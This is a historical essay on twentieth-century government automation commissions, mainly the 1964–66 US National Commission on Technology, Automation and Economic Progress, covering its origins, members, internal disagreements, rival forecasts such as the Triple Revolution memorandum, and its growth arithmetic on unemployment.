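# Government automation commissions of the twentieth century and what they got right

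## What the automation commissions were and why governments appointed them

Automation commissions were official inquiries into how new machines would affect people's work. Governments appointed them from the 1930s to the 1980s, usually when voters or trade unions feared that jobs were vanishing for good. The fullest report was *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), by the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress (the US Automation Commission). The U.S. Congress created the commission in August 1964 through *Public Law 88-444*. Its fourteen members came from business, unions, universities and the civil rights movement, and they had about a year to complete a study that looked ten years ahead.

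### How the American commission came about

When the Korean war ended in 1953, about 3 percent of the American labour force was out of work. Over the next decade the rate rose and fell with the business cycle, but each recovery left it a little higher than the last. A recession took it to 7.1 percent by May 1961. In February of that year, when 5.4 million people were looking for work, *Time* ran an article called "The Automation Jobless", which the economics blog Conversable Economist has since revisited. The magazine acknowledged that nobody had separated the jobs lost to machines from the jobs lost to the slump. Many of the experts it cited worried less about layoffs than about hiring, because the new industries had few openings for the unskilled and semiskilled workers whom automation was pushing out of the factories. In May, in the speech that proposed a moon landing, President Kennedy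 asked Congress for a programme to retrain several hundred thousand workers.

Senators then began to ask for an inquiry. In July 1963 Jacob Javits, a New York Republican, introduced a resolution for a presidential commission on automation and employment, with seats for industry, unions, academics, the general public and six senior officials. Philip Hart of Michigan introduced a bill in November 1963 with a different aim, which was to apply new technology, much of it the product of federal research, to the needs of communities and workers. His commission was to include members of both houses of Congress. Hubert Humphrey introduced another bill in January 1964.

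By then the White House wanted a commission too. President Johnson asked for one in his *State of the Union* address on 8 January 1964. Two weeks later, in *Remarks to the Members of the President's Advisory Committee on Labor-Management Policy*, he told a standing committee of business and union leaders that Kennedy's last request to them had been to look again at automation and the displacement of labour, and he renewed it. He sent Congress a draft bill in March with a covering note, *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*, in which he wrote of lost jobs and "the spectre of poverty in the midst of plenty".

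The U.S. Senate's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964), the record of a hearing on 6 July, includes the argument over who should serve on the commission. Officials wanted only private citizens. The Bureau of the Budget thought that serving officials and legislators could not judge freely, and that they would be better placed to weigh the recommendations if they had not written them. The Council of Economic Advisers argued that a mixed commission of officials, legislators and outsiders suits a problem that everyone already understands, whereas here somebody still had to "explore and define the nature of the problem". The Council was admitting, three years after the headlines, that the government did not know what automation was doing to employment.

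Senator Joseph Clark, who chaired the hearing, was not sure the country needed another report. His own subcommittee had just finished a long one on unemployment. He asked Luther Hodges, the Secretary of Commerce, what a commission could add, and invited him to be "quite candid, and, if you choose to be, rude". Hodges said it could coordinate what others had already found. Clark suggested its greater task was to educate the public, and Hodges agreed.

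Business lobbying had some influence on the final law. The Chamber of Commerce asked for five seats each for industry and labour; Congress required at least four seats, split equally between the two. The Chamber also objected to giving the commission power to compel witnesses, and the act does not include that power. The original title, National Commission on Automation and Technological Progress, was replaced by a longer one that put automation second, a change Hodges welcomed as a "larger scope". Congress capped the budget at $1 million, half of what the House committee had proposed.

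The mandate was broad because it combined the rival bills. Javits had wanted to know how fast technology was changing and what it would do to workers, and Congress now asked the members to estimate likely job displacement over ten years by industry, occupation and region. Congress also addressed Hart's concerns by requiring them to identify community needs that new technology could meet and the proper balance of public and private investment in meeting those needs. The members also had to recommend action by federal, state and local governments.

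### Members, staff and studies

Johnson named the fourteen members in December 1964. Howard Bowen, an economist who was president of the University of Iowa, chaired the commission. The union leaders were Walter Reuther of the car workers, Joseph Beirne of the communications workers and Albert Hayes of the machinists. The business members were Edwin Land of Polaroid, Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments, Philip Sporn, a former head of the utility American Electric Power, and John Snyder, who died in April 1965 and was replaced by Thomas Watson Jr of IBM. Watson dissociated himself from any recommendation involving computers because his company made and sold them. The academics were the sociologist Daniel Bell, the economist Robert Solow and the labour lawyer Benjamin Aaron. The other members were Whitney Young, who ran the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation; Anna Rosenberg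 Hoffman, a labour relations consultant; and Robert Ryan, who worked on regional development in Pennsylvania.

Zeman (1979), in *The Impacts of Computer/Communications on Employment in Canada*, a survey for the Canadian Department of Communications, saw the commission as reassurance rather than serious inquiry. He called its work "very political", a gathering of big business, big labour and friendly academics whose job was to dispel a small worry in optimistic times. He is partly right, since the argument over seats was plainly about interests. But a Republican senator had asked for an inquiry while Kennedy was still alive, so it was hardly a device of Johnson's, and the members did not always agree with one another. Zeman is also careless with facts, wrongly listing the economist Wassily Leontief as a member and dating the research from 1963, more than a year before the commission existed.

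The historian Andrew Meade McGee offers a more plausible reading of the politics in *Confronting Automation*. He describes an "automation panic" in the press and the public, interest groups that demanded action but disagreed about what it should be, and an administration that turned to economists for an authoritative answer.

The members were paid $100 a day and met for two days a month from January 1965. Because they worked part-time, they relied a good deal on the staff under Garth Mangum, the executive secretary. Frazier Kellogg, one of Mangum's two deputies, came from the staff of Clark's subcommittee. The heads of ten federal departments and agencies formed an advisory committee, and the Department of Labor lent the offices.

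Clark and Hodges had expected little original research, but the commission made free use of its power to hire outsiders. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected employment in 1975. Frank Lynn and the economist Edwin Mansfield studied how quickly inventions spread, and James Bright of Harvard examined whether automation raised or lowered the skill jobs required. Joseph Newhouse, a young staff analyst, wrote on banks. These papers fill most of the six appendix volumes to *Technology and the American economy*, which cover the outlook for technology and employment, its effects on jobs, adjustment to change, education, unmet needs, and statements from interested organisations. The second volume, the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress' *Employment impact of technology change* (1966), is 399 pages long.

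The main report marks each commissioned study with a dagger, and the members state in a footnote on the first page that "we endorse the findings of none". Credit for a shrewd forecast in an appendix therefore belongs to its author, and to the commission only where the members adopted the forecast in their own text.

The unemployment rate that had alarmed Congress fell from 5.1 percent when the law passed to 4.0 percent when the members finished writing. In an introduction he signed alone, Bowen credited the tax cuts and other budget measures of 1964 and after, and expected the war in Vietnam to lower the rate further. The members drew on this fall to argue that weak spending, rather than rapid technological change, was the root of high unemployment in the 1950s. They also lost some of their audience as unemployment fell. People in Washington had started to worry about inflation instead, and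 Bowen had to insist that the questions were as urgent as they had been a year earlier.

### The terms of the argument

Much of the disagreement over automation arose because people used the same words for different things. Strictly, automation means machines that control their own operation, such as a computer that opens and shuts the valves of a chemical plant. In practice, the inquiries often used the word for any labour-saving technology. The US Automation Commission mostly preferred "technological change", and Bowen's examples of it range from the electronic computer to frozen food and self-service shops.

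Displacement is the loss of a particular job by a particular worker, whatever happens to total employment. A miner who loses his job to a cutting machine has been displaced even if a factory hires him the following week. Officials sometimes used the word more loosely. When Senator Jennings Randolph of West Virginia learned that the federal government would spend $165 million on computers in one year, he asked how many employees they would displace. The Bureau of the Budget sent him figures for each agency and explained that nearly all of these employees would move to other work.

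Average unemployment figures understate how many people lose their jobs. In 1964 the United States had 3.9 million unemployed on an average day, but 14.1 million people were out of work at some point in the year. The commission estimated that between a third and a half of them had lost their jobs permanently or indefinitely, for many reasons besides technology.

Technological unemployment is a lasting rise in total unemployment caused by labour-saving technology. If computers replaced half of a country's clerks, and the national unemployment rate was still two points higher ten years later as a result, the country would have technological unemployment. Even displacement on a huge scale need not lead to it, provided that other jobs appear and the displaced workers can get them.

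Unemployment is structural when it persists because the jobless lack the skills or other traits that vacancies require, or live in the wrong place, as when miners sit idle in Appalachia while electronics firms in California advertise for technicians. Technology can cause this mismatch, and so can a factory's move to a cheaper region. The usual remedy is retraining or help with moving.

The commission doubted that the distinction between employable and unemployable workers was so firm. It pictured a labour queue, ordered by workers' appeal to employers, who hire from the front and move further back as business improves. A worker at the back looks unemployable in a slump but gets hired in a boom without having learned anything new.

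Output per man-hour is the quantity of goods and services produced for each hour worked. A factory where 100 people make 1,000 radios in an eight-hour day produces 1.25 radios per man-hour. Economists had no meaningful way to count inventions, so they used the national figure as a rough measure of technical progress. It is rough because better schooling and more equipment also raise it.

Total demand is all the spending on an economy's output. A government can raise it by, for instance, cutting income tax so that households have more to spend. If output per man-hour at the radio factory rises by a tenth and customers buy a tenth more radios, the factory needs the same number of hours of work as before. If sales don't change, it needs about 9 percent fewer. The calculation for a whole economy must also include the number of people who want jobs, which is usually growing.

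### The other inquiries

The U.S. government had studied the subject before 1964. During the Depression, the Works Progress Administration, the federal work relief agency, ran a research project on new industrial techniques and the chances of re-employment. A congressional subcommittee held hearings on automation in 1955. After 1966, the debate subsided in North America for a decade. Zeman attributed this to the commission's authority, especially its statistics, which the pessimists could not match.

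In several other countries, governments appointed commissions after a dispute at one employer. In Canada, railway crews walked out in 1964 over trains that would run straight through the towns where crews had always changed. In Australia, Fraser (1980) said in *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Technological Change in Australia* that his government had acted after "widespread public debate" and concern about possible harm. The Australian Bank Employees Union's *Technology and the threats to jobs* traces the inquiry to a dispute at Telecom, the national telephone company, over equipment that would displace technicians. The two accounts are compatible, but Fraser, as prime minister, had reasons to leave the dispute out. Rupert Myers chaired the committee and delivered its findings in *Technological change in Australia* (Myers, 1980).

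Another round of commissions followed the arrival of the microprocessor, a computer on a single chip that was cheap enough for offices and small machines. Zeman found near panic in Western Europe by 1979. A British white-collar union warned on a poster, "Ignore the chip long enough and your job will go away". Sweden and Norway set up commissions that Zeman expected to report around the start of 1980. The United States, where chip-making was creating jobs, followed later with a panel report from the National Academy of Sciences (1987).

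The bodies in the table differ a good deal in kind. One was a judge sitting alone, another a pair of French civil servants.

| Date | Country | Inquiry | Who set it up | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1935 | United States | Research project on industrial techniques and re-employment | Works Progress Administration | Mass unemployment in the Depression |
| 1955 | United States | Hearings on automation | Congressional joint economic committee | Rapid spread of new machinery in civilian industry |
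| 1964–66 | United States | US Automation Commission | Congress; President Johnson chose the members | A decade of creeping unemployment |
| 1964–65 | Canada | Freedman inquiry into railway "run-throughs" | Federal labour minister | Walkout by train crews |
| 1969–72 | India | Dandekar committee on automation | Central government | Union resistance to office computers, above all in life insurance |
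| 1976–78 | France | Nora and Minc report | President Giscard d'Estaing | How to steer the computerisation of society |
| 1978–79 | Britain | Studies by the Central Policy Review Staff and the Department of Employment | Central government | Alarm about the microprocessor |
| 1978–80 | Australia | Myers committee | Fraser government | Public debate and the Telecom dispute |
| 1979–80 | Netherlands | Rathenau advisory group | Science policy minister | Concern about chips and society |
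| 1987 | United States | Panel on Technology and Employment | The national academies' joint policy committee | Renewed concern about computers and jobs |

### What it takes to have been right

Old forecasts are easy to overrate because a reader who knows what happened can find a sentence in almost any long report that seems to predict it. A claim should count as right only if it was specific, later events confirmed it, and it was more accurate than rival claims of its day.

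Some of the American commission's statements were almost impossible to contradict, such as its prediction that the near future would be "a time of rapid technological progress". The commission also reported a checkable projection that 88.7 million Americans would have jobs in 1975, up from 70.4 million in 1964. The same projection had farm employment falling by about another million, which could also be checked, but farm work had been shrinking so fast for so long that a correct guess deserves little credit.

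The most important rival forecasts came from pessimists such as Donald Michael, who wrote the short book *Cybernation: The Silent Conquest* (1962). According to Zeman, Michael expected computers to take over the work of managers and professionals as well as factory hands, and thought that service industries could not replace the lost jobs for long. He gave no dates, however, so his forecast is not as specific as it should be. Others held that the country would soon produce so much that paid employment would become obsolete. The commission described this view in order to reject it.

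Conditional forecasts need more care to judge. The figure for 1975 assumed 3 percent unemployment that year, so it could be wrong because the statisticians had misjudged technology or because a government had let unemployment rise. Only the first error would count against their understanding of automation. But allowing for conditions can excuse too much. The commission wrote in advance that if unemployment crept up again, public policy would be to blame and not machines, which would let it claim to be right almost whatever happened. It deserves credit for that claim only if there is separate evidence of the effects of policy and of machines.

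Congress asked for a ten-year outlook, and Bowen said plainly that the members had not tried to predict the distant future. It is therefore fair to judge their forecasts by what had happened by around 1975, and not by what computers did to offices in the 1990s.

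## Hearings, witnesses and the commissioners' own disagreements

Congress had been taking testimony on automation for nearly a decade when it created the US Automation Commission. Walter Reuther, Joseph Beirne and John Snyder testified at the 1955 hearings and joined the commission nine years later. One argument from those hearings, over working hours, was still unsettled when the commission finished.

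### What Congress heard in 1955

Wright Patman, a Texas congressman, chaired the nine days of hearings. His subcommittee of the Joint Committee on the Economic Report published its findings in November 1955 in *Automation and Technological Change*. The report listed 27 witnesses. About half came from business, including Ralph Cordiner of General Electric, D. J. Davis of Ford and several makers of machine tools. Six spoke for unions. The rest were officials, scientists and economists, such as Vannevar Bush of the Carnegie Institution and Edwin Nourse, a former chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers. The testimony covered metalworking, chemicals, electronics, transport, communications and office work.

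Nobody on the list opposed automation. Reuther, then head of the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a union federation, came closest to alarm. According to Time's *Automation*, a news report on his appearance, he described an engine-block line where 41 workers did a job that had once taken 117. He expected electronic controls to run entire plants and offices one day and warned of mass unemployment if the government did not start planning.

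The subcommittee was more disturbed by the shortage of scientists, technicians and skilled workers that almost all the witnesses expected. Some pointed out that the Soviet Union was graduating engineers nearly twice as fast as the United States. A. V. Astin, who directed the National Bureau of Standards, blamed the high schools, which he thought paid too little to attract anyone able to teach science.

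Patman and his colleagues proposed no major economic legislation. They thought the Employment Act of 1946, which committed the government to promoting employment, was enough if officials took it seriously. They mainly recommended keeping the economy growing so that people who lost one job could find another. They also wanted employers to count retraining and displacement as part of the cost of a new machine.

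### How the predictions turned out

Witnesses in 1955 disagreed most clearly about working hours. The factory week had fallen from about 60 hours at the turn of the century to 45 in the mid-1920s and 40 by the time of the hearings, and people were talking of 30 or 35 before long. Union witnesses expected hours to keep falling markedly. Most of the industrialists thought people would prefer new goods to more time off, and a few expected a labour shortage. The industrialists were right, as the factory week was still about 40 hours in 1965. The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress later reported that average annual hours across the economy had been falling by only 0.3 to 0.4 percent a year. At that pace, a 40-hour week shortens by at most about an hour and a half in a decade. Predictions of an age of leisure continued despite this evidence. Akst (2013), in the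 retrospective *Automation Anxiety*, notes that the futurist Herman Kahn was predicting a four-day week and 13 weeks of holiday as late as 1967.

The subcommittee also expected computers to take over airline reservations. By the mid-1960s American Airlines was running its bookings through an IBM system.

Reuther's warning is harder to judge, because he gave no date and made it conditional on the government failing to plan. Unemployment did rise until 1961, though testimony cannot establish whether automation contributed. But by the end of 1965 it had fallen back to about 4 percent, far from the catastrophe he described, even though factories had kept automating.

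The subcommittee was better informed about which places would suffer. It had heard that automation in Detroit meant unemployment in South Bend, Indiana, where Studebaker built cars, and it knew that diesel locomotives had eliminated jobs in the railway town of Altoona, Pennsylvania. Studebaker's president, James Nance, was one of the witnesses. The company closed its South Bend car plant in December 1963. Weak sales were a major cause, so the closure supports the warning about unemployment in South Bend more than the claim that automation would cause it.

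### What a witness can and cannot know

Hearings are good for collecting facts like Reuther's engine-block example. Few people outside the industry would have known it, and it shows how far one machine could cut the labour in one task. But we can't tell from it whether the new line produced more engines, what became of the other 76 workers, or how many plants had a similar one.

Testimony about one plant was hard to generalize to the whole country. In 1963 *Life* magazine photographed a machine tool called the Milwaukee-Matic surrounded by the 18 workers it could replace. As Akst recounts, a union official told the magazine that without a shorter week 60 percent of his members would be out of a job. There were 180 of these machines in the United States. If each had replaced 18 people, they would have displaced 3,240 in total, or roughly one in 20,000 of the Americans then at work. Many other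 machines were displacing people too, but no number of witnesses could have added up all the jobs lost or subtracted the jobs that appeared elsewhere.

Hearings also favour people with an organisation behind them. The Joint Committee on the Economic Report partly recognised this when it observed that mass production kept countless television repairmen, garage mechanics and salesmen in work, and that they were "less conspicuous, and less vocal" than the factory workers who lost out. None of these service and sales workers testified. No one who had lost a job to a machine testified either, although the union presidents could be seen as speaking for them.

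Most witnesses had something to gain. The machine-tool makers sold the equipment, and the employers who worried about a shortage of engineers would have benefited if the public had paid to train more. That is a reason to discount their forecasts, but less of a reason to doubt their reports from their own shops. The union leaders' welcome for automation deserves some weight because it conceded a bargaining position, but they also had a reputation for obstruction to live down. The subcommittee knew it had too few aggregate figures and asked for better statistics on productivity and movement between occupations, which was probably its most useful request.

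### The 1962 report and the Senate hearings

Kennedy instead put the interested parties on one committee and asked them to agree. The President's Advisory Committee on Labor-Management Policy produced *The Benefits and Problems Incident to Automation and Other Technological Advances* in 1962. Its members agreed that the country needed technical progress for its welfare and defence, that it could have this progress without sacrificing human values, and that doing so would take both private and government action. An employer and a union president could accept all three propositions and still disagree about who should pay for a displaced worker's retraining. Two years later, Johnson asked the committee to look at the subject again, which suggests that he did not think it had finished the job.

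By then the mood in Congress had changed, more because of unemployment than because of changes in the machines. Patman's subcommittee had worked in a prosperous year and warned that a recession could greatly magnify the problems of adjustment. When Jacob Javits introduced his resolution for a commission in July 1963, he called the readjustment of displaced workers a major national problem, "particularly in view of the current level of general unemployment". The resolution would also have required the commission to establish how general unemployment was related to technical progress. Senators had begun to see that they could not answer this question about totals by calling more witnesses.

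Clark's subcommittee had heard 26 witnesses on this subject before the hearing of 6 July 1964, at which Hodges and Willard Wirtz, the Secretary of Labor, appeared. Wirtz brought Leon Greenberg, who headed productivity and technological studies at the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The U.S. Senate record of that day also contains letters and statements from the main union federation, the Chamber of Commerce, the chairman of United Aircraft and several academics. John Diebold, an automation consultant who had testified in 1955, also wrote, as did Albert Hayes of the machinists' union, who became a commissioner within months.

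Clark hoped the new commission would also consider how disarmament might affect employment. Congress left disarmament out of the mandate, although the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency got a seat on the commission's advisory committee.

### The Triple Revolution

While the bills were in committee, Johnson received a much more radical account of the problem. On 22 March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, a group of 35 people, sent him an open memorandum. W. H. Ferry had organised it from the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions, a Californian research centre where he was vice-president. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with automatic machinery. Most of the memorandum was about cybernation.

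The signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economists Gunnar Myrdal and Robert Heilbroner, the socialists Norman Thomas and Michael Harrington, the civil rights organiser Bayard Rustin and the student activists Tom Hayden and Todd Gitlin. An industrialist and a computer consultant also signed, but most of the group were professors, writers and campaigners. Another signatory, Ben Seligman, was research director of the retail clerks' union and also sent a statement to Clark's subcommittee.

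The signatories believed that cybernated industry would have an almost unlimited capacity to produce and would need fewer and fewer workers, with the unskilled losing their jobs first. But most households need a wage to buy things. As jobs disappeared, so would the incomes that paid for the goods, and the country would have both idle machines and poor families. The signatories concluded that income should no longer depend on having a job, and that every family should have a right to an adequate income. For the transition, they proposed large public works, cheap housing, public transport, union representation for the unemployed and some government restraint on the use of new technology.

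Much of this came from Robert Theobald, an economist who also signed. He had made the underlying forecast in a magazine essay in May 1963, and The Nation's *This Week in 'Nation' History* reprints the central passage. Theobald wrote that unemployment would rise, mainly among the unskilled, older workers, the young and minorities, and that "No conceivable rate of economic growth will avoid this result." He was largely right about who was most exposed, but he was soon proved wrong about growth. The economy grew by a little over 4.5 percent a year from the end of 1960 to the end of 1965, and unemployment fell from 5.6 to 4.1 percent.

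The commissioners addressed the memorandum's thesis on the first page of their report, without mentioning the memorandum by name. They called the expectation of "a glut of productivity" an "extreme" view, and wrote that the evidence did not support it and that it distracted people from real problems. They disagreed just as firmly with anyone who thought there was no problem.

They argued partly from statistics, which showed productivity growing faster than before the war but without a sharp break. They also pointed to how much the country still lacked. The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress cited a National Planning Association study of the national goals drawn up by an Eisenhower commission. Even if output grew by 4 percent a year, the country would fall $150 billion short of meeting all of them in 1975, a gap equal to more than a fifth of everything the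 United States produced in 1965. In a paper for the commission, Juanita Kreps and Joseph Spengler calculated that the working week could fall to 22 hours by 1985, but only if Americans took all their productivity gains as leisure and nobody's income rose in the meantime.

Theobald had never denied, however, that people need the things on a list of national goals. He complained that the people with unmet needs had no money, while those with money had few such needs. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether people who are already comfortable will keep buying more. Heilbroner thought there had to be a limit. He reviewed a 1966 book by the economist Herbert Simon, who expected the average family to be earning $28,000 a year soon after 2000. In the review, Heilbroner calculated that the same growth rate would bring the average to $224,000 a century after he was writing, and he found it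 hard to believe that households would spend it all. Simon replied that people would think of ways to spend it. Akst judges that Simon was right about the spending but much too optimistic about incomes, which later stagnated for middle-class families.

Daniel Bell, the sociologist on the commission, later called the cybernetic revolution illusory because the great jump in productivity never came. The writer Martin Ford has defended the memorandum as premature, pointing to the stagnant wages and falling labour share of income that began in the 1970s and 1980s. But the signatories described the revolution as already under way in 1964, and their forecast failed for the following decade. Their worry about how the gains would be shared has held up better. The commissioners themselves asked Congress to study a minimum income, though they did so because of poverty rather than a shortage of work.

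### The split inside the commission

All fourteen members signed the report, but the letter at the front refers only to "general agreement", and several members used footnotes to record where they disagreed.

Three union leaders, Beirne, Hayes and Reuther, joined by Anna Rosenberg Hoffman and Whitney Young, wrote that the report lacked "the tone of urgency" its subject required. They accepted that the economic problems could be solved, and blamed politicians who would mobilise for war but not for full employment. They added that Black Americans had already waited 300 years. Their main statistic was that productivity growth had risen by more than 50 percent since before the war. This is true of the whole private economy, where the rate rose from 2 to 3.2 percent a year. Outside farming it rose only from 2 to 2.5 percent, so the statistic is weaker evidence of upheaval in factories and offices.

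Philip Sporn, with Patrick Haggerty's support, objected by contrast that the report gave technology too little credit for American living standards. He saw automation as the next step in a 200-year history rather than a departure from it. Yet he also wanted vigorous programmes, without delay, for people displaced by new machines, partly because this help would reduce resistance to the machines. He and Reuther were closer on what to do for laid-off workers than their footnotes make them appear.

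The commissioners disagreed sharply about planning. Most members favoured a permanent body of distinguished private citizens to discuss national goals and monitor social change. The three union leaders, this time with Bell and Young, thought this much too timid. They wanted national economic planning of the kind they saw in Western Europe and Canada, in which government, business and unions agree on forecasts and priorities and then act on them voluntarily. Sporn thought even the discussion body went too far. He wrote that giving one official agency the continuing study of national goals was "the denial of the essence of a free society".

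Bell's position shows that the members can't be sorted simply into alarmed and relaxed. He had dismissed predictions of a jobless population as "silly" in 1956, and he did not sign the comment about urgency, but he wanted planning. The smaller disputes also produced some odd alliances.

| Subject | Who objected | Their view |
|---|---|---|
| Making state employment offices federal | Sporn, Haggerty | States should keep control, since variety encourages experiment |
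| Voluntary listing of job vacancies | Hayes, Reuther, Young | Federal contractors should have to list theirs at once, and other employers too if the voluntary system failed |
| Using Federal Reserve banks to develop poor regions | Sporn; separately Beirne, Hayes and Reuther | The banks were the wrong bodies for the task |
| Making work more pleasant at the expense of output | Haggerty, Sporn | Firms that did so would become less competitive |
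| A tax proposal in the chapter on working life | Sporn, Haggerty, Beirne, Hayes, Reuther | The poorest would get little or nothing |
| Social spending during the Vietnam war | Beirne, Hayes, Reuther, Bell, Young | Urgent needs should be met even if other civilian spending had to give way |

The commission published almost nothing about its most serious disagreement. While it was sitting, Johnson asked it to consider the proper length of the working day, week, year and lifetime, a subject that had divided unions and employers in 1955. The members spent many hours on this and on overtime pay but could not agree on a single meaningful recommendation. They then decided unanimously that there was no point in publishing their differences, so the final report does not show who argued what or how close they came to agreement.

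Some of the dissents closely follow the dissenters' own interests. Hayes and Reuther wanted to force employers to list vacancies with the public employment service, but would have exempted workplaces that hired through a union hall. Sporn, who had run a utility that burned Appalachian coal, objected to blaming technology for the region's troubles. He argued that customers had come to prefer other fuels, and that new machinery had since helped the coal industry grow by about a quarter in four years. He knew the industry far better than most of his colleagues, but an industry can grow that much without hiring anybody, and the commission had taken notice of Appalachia because of the miners' jobs.

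Thomas Watson stood aside from recommendations on computers. His colleagues proposed a national computer system to match workers with vacancies, in one version with a terminal for any employer who wanted it, and research into regional computer centres for medical records. Watson's company, IBM, would have been an obvious supplier for both. He is the only member whom the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress lists as having stood aside, although Haggerty's company, Texas Instruments, made electronic components of the kind that computers use.

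## National growth figures and the cause of unemployment

The US Automation Commission used national statistics to find the totals that witnesses could not supply. Its members concluded that unemployment had crept up after 1953 because spending had grown too slowly. They thought new machines partly determined which workers lost their jobs, but that the number of people out of work, and how long they stayed out, depended on the level of spending. Most of their advice rests on this diagnosis. If they were right, a government could keep people employed through tax cuts and public spending, however quickly machines improved.

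### The growth sum

Suppose that workers produce 2.8 percent more in each hour than they did last year. To keep everyone busy, sales have to rise by 2.8 percent. They have to rise further if more people want jobs, and a little less if the average person works shorter hours, because the same work then goes round more people. The unemployment rate therefore holds steady when:

growth of output = growth of output per man-hour + growth of the labour force − fall in average hours

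If output grows more slowly than this, unemployment rises.

The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress expected output per man-hour to grow by about 2.8 percent a year over the next decade, and the labour force by 1.9 percent as baby boomers reached working age. It also expected working hours to keep falling by 0.3 to 0.4 percent a year. Adding the first two figures and subtracting the third gives 4.3 to 4.4 percent. The commission wrote that output had to grow "in excess of 4 percent" a year just to stop unemployment from rising, and that the economy had seldom, if ever, grown faster than 3.5 percent for long.

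Stanley Ruttenberg, the Labor Department's manpower administrator, made the same calculation for legislators in April 1965, in the joint hearings printed as U.S. Congress' *1965 Manpower Report of the President* (1965). He also estimated that holding unemployment steady required growth of more than 4 percent, and thought reducing it would take over 4.75 percent. Ben Seligman, who had signed the Triple Revolution memorandum, used similar figures for a gloomier argument in Commentary's *Automation and the State*. With 60 million people in the private labour force and productivity rising by 3.6 percent a year, he calculated that the country needed 2.1 million new jobs a year to offset productivity gains and another 1.5 million for young people starting work.

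Pessimists and optimists could accept the same calculation because it is only an accounting identity. A rise in unemployment is consistent with either productivity growing too fast or spending growing too slowly. The commission needed separate evidence about which of the two had changed, and about whether a government could do anything about it.

The members argued that unemployment would have risen less if productivity or the labour force had grown more slowly, if hours had fallen faster, or if output had grown more. They thought that holding back productivity would be "utterly self-defeating", because it would also hold back living standards. That left spending as the main way to limit unemployment.

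The report's best-known line, that "technology eliminates jobs, not work", is part of this argument. A machine can eliminate the job of loading coal by hand, but there is still work for the loader as long as people want more goods and services and have the money to pay for them. The members held the government responsible for the second condition, calling it a "continuous obligation of economic policy" to keep purchasing power growing as fast as the country's capacity to produce.

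Farming was the extreme case. Between 1947 and 1964, farm productivity rose by 5.7 percent a year while farm output rose by only 1.4 percent, and the number of farmers and farm workers fell from 8.2 million to 4.8 million. Yet total national employment rose by about a fifth over nearly the same period. The slogan was true of the economy as a whole, but it was little comfort to the people who had left farming. The commission acknowledged that too many of them had exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto.

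### What went wrong between 1953 and 1960

Output grew by 5.2 percent a year from 1947 to 1953, and unemployment in 1953 was 2.9 percent. For the rest of the decade output grew by 2.4 percent a year while annual labour force growth rose from 1 to 1.5 percent, and by the end of 1960 unemployment was 5.6 percent. The commission calculated that another 0.4 percentage points of output growth a year would have prevented the entire rise in unemployment, and it blamed "passive public policy" for the shortfall.

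This figure of 0.4 is too small. It implies that growth of 2.8 percent a year would have been enough. The commission's own table shows average hours falling by about 0.6 percent a year in this period, so the sum balances only if productivity was growing by about 1.9 percent, far below the 2.8 percent the members called normal. They knew there was a problem, because they warned in a footnote that they had assumed productivity would rise no faster than it actually did.

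But productivity tends to sag when sales are weak, since firms keep people on without enough for them to do. If sales had picked up, firms would have given those people more to do before hiring others. With productivity growing at its normal rate, the economy needed 3.7 percent growth.

| Percent a year | 1953–60, productivity as recorded | 1953–60, productivity at its normal rate | The decade from 1966 |
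|---|---|---|---|
| Output per man-hour | 1.9 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Labour force | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Fall in average hours | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Output growth needed | 2.8 | 3.7 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

The shortfall was therefore nearer 1.3 points a year than 0.4. Arthur Okun, an economist on the staff of the Council of Economic Advisers, published a rule of thumb in 1962 that gives a similar figure. He found that lowering unemployment by one point took roughly 3 percent more output, which implies a little over one extra point of growth a year over the seven years.

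People also come back into the labour force when jobs appear. In lectures in Stockholm, reprinted by the U.S. Congress, Robert Solow cited an estimate that unemployment in 1962 would have been 9.5 percent if it had counted people who had stopped looking because there was no work. On the same basis, the 1953 rate was 4.8 percent.

The task was therefore about three times as large as the commission made it look. Its conclusion still holds, because even 3.7 percent was well below the growth the country achieved before 1953 and again after 1960. But readers of the report would have wrongly thought that full employment had been easy to reach throughout the 1950s.

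The better evidence against blaming machines was the timing of productivity growth. Solow pointed out that manufacturing productivity had grown fastest just after the war, not in more recent years. If rapid technical progress were enough to cause mass unemployment, unemployment should have been high in the late 1940s and early 1950s, but it was low.

### The labour queue

The commission described a labour queue, which it compared to a "shapeup", the line-up at which dock foremen picked their crews. On this view, a boom should help the people at the back most, because everybody at the front already has a job. This was the commission's answer to the objection that, even if spending was too low, an employer might have had no use for a labourer who left school at 14.

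As business improved in 1965, unemployment fell most among workers with the least schooling. The rate fell from 7.6 to 5.9 percent among those with eight years of schooling or less, from 4.8 to 4.1 percent among high school graduates with no further education, and from 1.5 to 1.4 percent among college graduates.

The idea of a queue could also explain why the least educated had been doing so badly. Between 1952 and 1965 the share of workers who had finished high school rose from 43.3 to 57.5 percent, while the share with no more than eight years of schooling fell from 37.9 to 23.4 percent. Someone who had left school early was therefore much nearer the back of the queue in 1965 than in 1952, even if no job had become harder to do. Employers with plenty of applicants could use a diploma to choose among them quickly.

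Richard Lester, a labour economist at Princeton, described how employers chose workers in Killingsworth, Lester and colleagues' *Comments on "The Concept of Job Vacancies in a Dynamic Theory"* (1966). He had studied 82 manufacturers around Trenton, New Jersey, and found that four-fifths filled all or most of their better jobs by promoting their own staff. Such a firm judges a new labourer by whether he could become a foreman, and turns away people who could do the labouring well. This supports the commission's suspicion that hiring standards had little to do with the work at hand. But a firm that hires for a forty-year career has less reason to relax its standards because of one busy year.

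Nat Weinberg, an economist for Reuther's union, the United Auto Workers, presented more evidence at the April 1965 hearings. In the year after the tax cut, employment of unskilled labourers outside farming rose by 8.8 percent, compared with 2.4 percent for all workers. The number of household servants fell by 4.2 percent, presumably because some had found better jobs. The government's list of areas with substantial and persistent unemployment shrank from 560 to 470. Weinberg was arguing for his union's policy, but his figures came from the Department of Labor.

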